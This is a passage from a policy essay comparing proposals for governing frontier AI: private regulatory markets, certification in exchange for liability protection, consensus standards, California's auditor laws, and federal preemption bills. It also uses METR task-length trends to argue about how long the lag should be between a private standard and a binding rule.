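Several proposals would have private bodies do the detailed work while government keeps control. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators and require each AI developer to buy supervision from one. The government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum level of risk, and the regulators would compete to find the cheapest way of achieving them. A regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes would lose its licence.

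Developers may shop for the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies, which also earn fees from the companies they judge, gave high ratings to many bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The problem could be worse in frontier AI because there are so few developers. If six companies were split evenly among three regulators, a regulator would lose half its income when one client left. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to monitor results and punish lax regulators. That works for frequent harms, but a regulator could miss a catastrophic risk for years before anything went wrong. Assigning regulators to developers at random would remove the temptation to please clients, but also most of the competition that is meant to produce better methods.

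Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the Trump White House on AI, prefers an opt-in system. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers. To encourage developers to join, he would protect those that are certified from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

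Protection from lawsuits over misuse is worth little to developers if courts seldom make them pay for it anyway. If courts often do, the protection is valuable, but victims lose compensation and developers lose one reason to be careful. Ball would reply that the certifier's standards replace the threat of a lawsuit. This is reasonable if the standards are good, so the government's oversight of the certifiers is the most important part of the scheme.

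Mueller and Yoo's *Taking Standards Seriously* favors the older approach of open consensus standards. This approach best addresses the complaint that three large laboratories are writing rules for everyone, but it is slow. A three-year ISO project begun when Anthropic published its first policy would have finished around September 2026, by which time Anthropic had rewritten the policy several times. Consensus bodies could still usefully set standards for things that change slowly, such as vocabulary, report formats and the independence of auditors.

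California has enacted part of this agenda. Like Ball's scheme, an early draft of SB 813 would have let developers use certification as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Newsom signed a more modest version on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the state will give official credentials to "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. An audit can help a company reduce its liability for harm.

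A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state from January 2029. They must keep their reports for at least ten years and can't review their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. Their written procedures must refer to applicable standards, including those of ISO, so private standards will shape official audits. Nine days after signing, Newsom ordered state agencies to move some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier AI companies.

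It makes some sense for California to establish an auditing profession before audits are compulsory, because Congress or another state can't sensibly require audits if nobody qualified is available to do them. The FRONTIER Act would add the requirement that California left out. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the act would make frontier developers submit to review by independent verification organisations, as well as publish risk plans and report incidents.

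As introduced on 23 July, the federal bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, so a weak federal law could remove stronger state ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only less stringent state laws, but that her Republican co-author hasn't yet agreed. A Senate draft reported in September goes further in both regulating companies and overriding states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

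Companies have a fair complaint about conflicting rules. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the head of a technology trade association said at a panel in December that differing state requirements are especially expensive for small businesses. Trahan's revision only partly addresses this complaint, since a company could still face one federal standard and several stricter state ones. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to add their own.

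### Six months at the speed of AI

Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, told the same panel that a proposed three-year limit on state laws was too long, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, give a rough measure of this pace. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4, the leading model when Anthropic published its first policy, at about three and a half minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models when SB 53 came into force, at more than five hours. A later correction lowered recent figures by up to 20 percent, but the increase over the 27 months between the policy and the law is still at least 70-fold.

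The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimate that task length has recently doubled about every four months. If that continues, task length grows by a factor of 2^(L/4) during a lag of L months.

| Delay | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month lag | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| EU postponement for job-applicant software, 16 months | 4 | 16 times |
| Three-year limit on state laws | 9 | 512 times |
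| Average rule in GAO's study, four years | 12 | 4,096 times |

The lower rows aren't forecasts, because few trends of this kind last four years. Even the six-month figure is uncertain. Growth would be about fourfold with METR's estimate of 89 days per doubling, but 1.8-fold with the seven-month doubling time that held from 2019 to 2025. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models had reached 16 hours by spring 2026.

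A factor of 2.8 matters more for some requirements than for others. Suppose a private standard calls for extra security once a model can carry out a cyberattack that would take an expert ten hours, and today's best models manage six. Six months later they would manage 17, having passed the threshold about three months into the lag. Companies outside the standard could release those models without the extra security until the rule took effect. But a duty to report break-ins within 72 hours would be as useful at the end of the lag as at the start.

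Faster progress also shortens the best lag, because the harm from companies outside the standard grows while officials wait. The best lag in the earlier example was about eight months, but it would fall to about four if the yearly harm doubled every four months along with task length. Nobody has shown that harm follows task length so closely, and it may grow more slowly as defences improve. Still, a six-month lag could be somewhat too long for frontier AI, even though it is slightly too short for an ordinary product.

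Automatic copying would be risky here as well. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between September 2023 and February 2026, about one every seven months. If a law had turned each version into a rule six months later, the version that removed the pledge to pause would have become law in August 2026. An agency with a veto like the one in the toy law would probably have prevented this. But it would have had 90 days to decide whether to overrule a company that knew its own models better than any official did.

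A sensible division would put incident reporting, auditor access and whistleblower protection in a statute, because these duties don't depend on what the latest model can do. An agency could then update thresholds and tests more often than every six months, starting from the private bodies' drafts. The FRONTIER Act has most of these statutory duties, but fast updates would also require an agency with enough technical staff.

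The six-month period also has to start from a private standard, and the industry doesn't yet have a common one. The signatories of the White House accord have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, and each company may write its own. If officials treated that date as the start, a binding rule would be due at the end of July. The new Congress would have to pass the necessary statute, and the agency would then have to write the rule, all in less than seven months.
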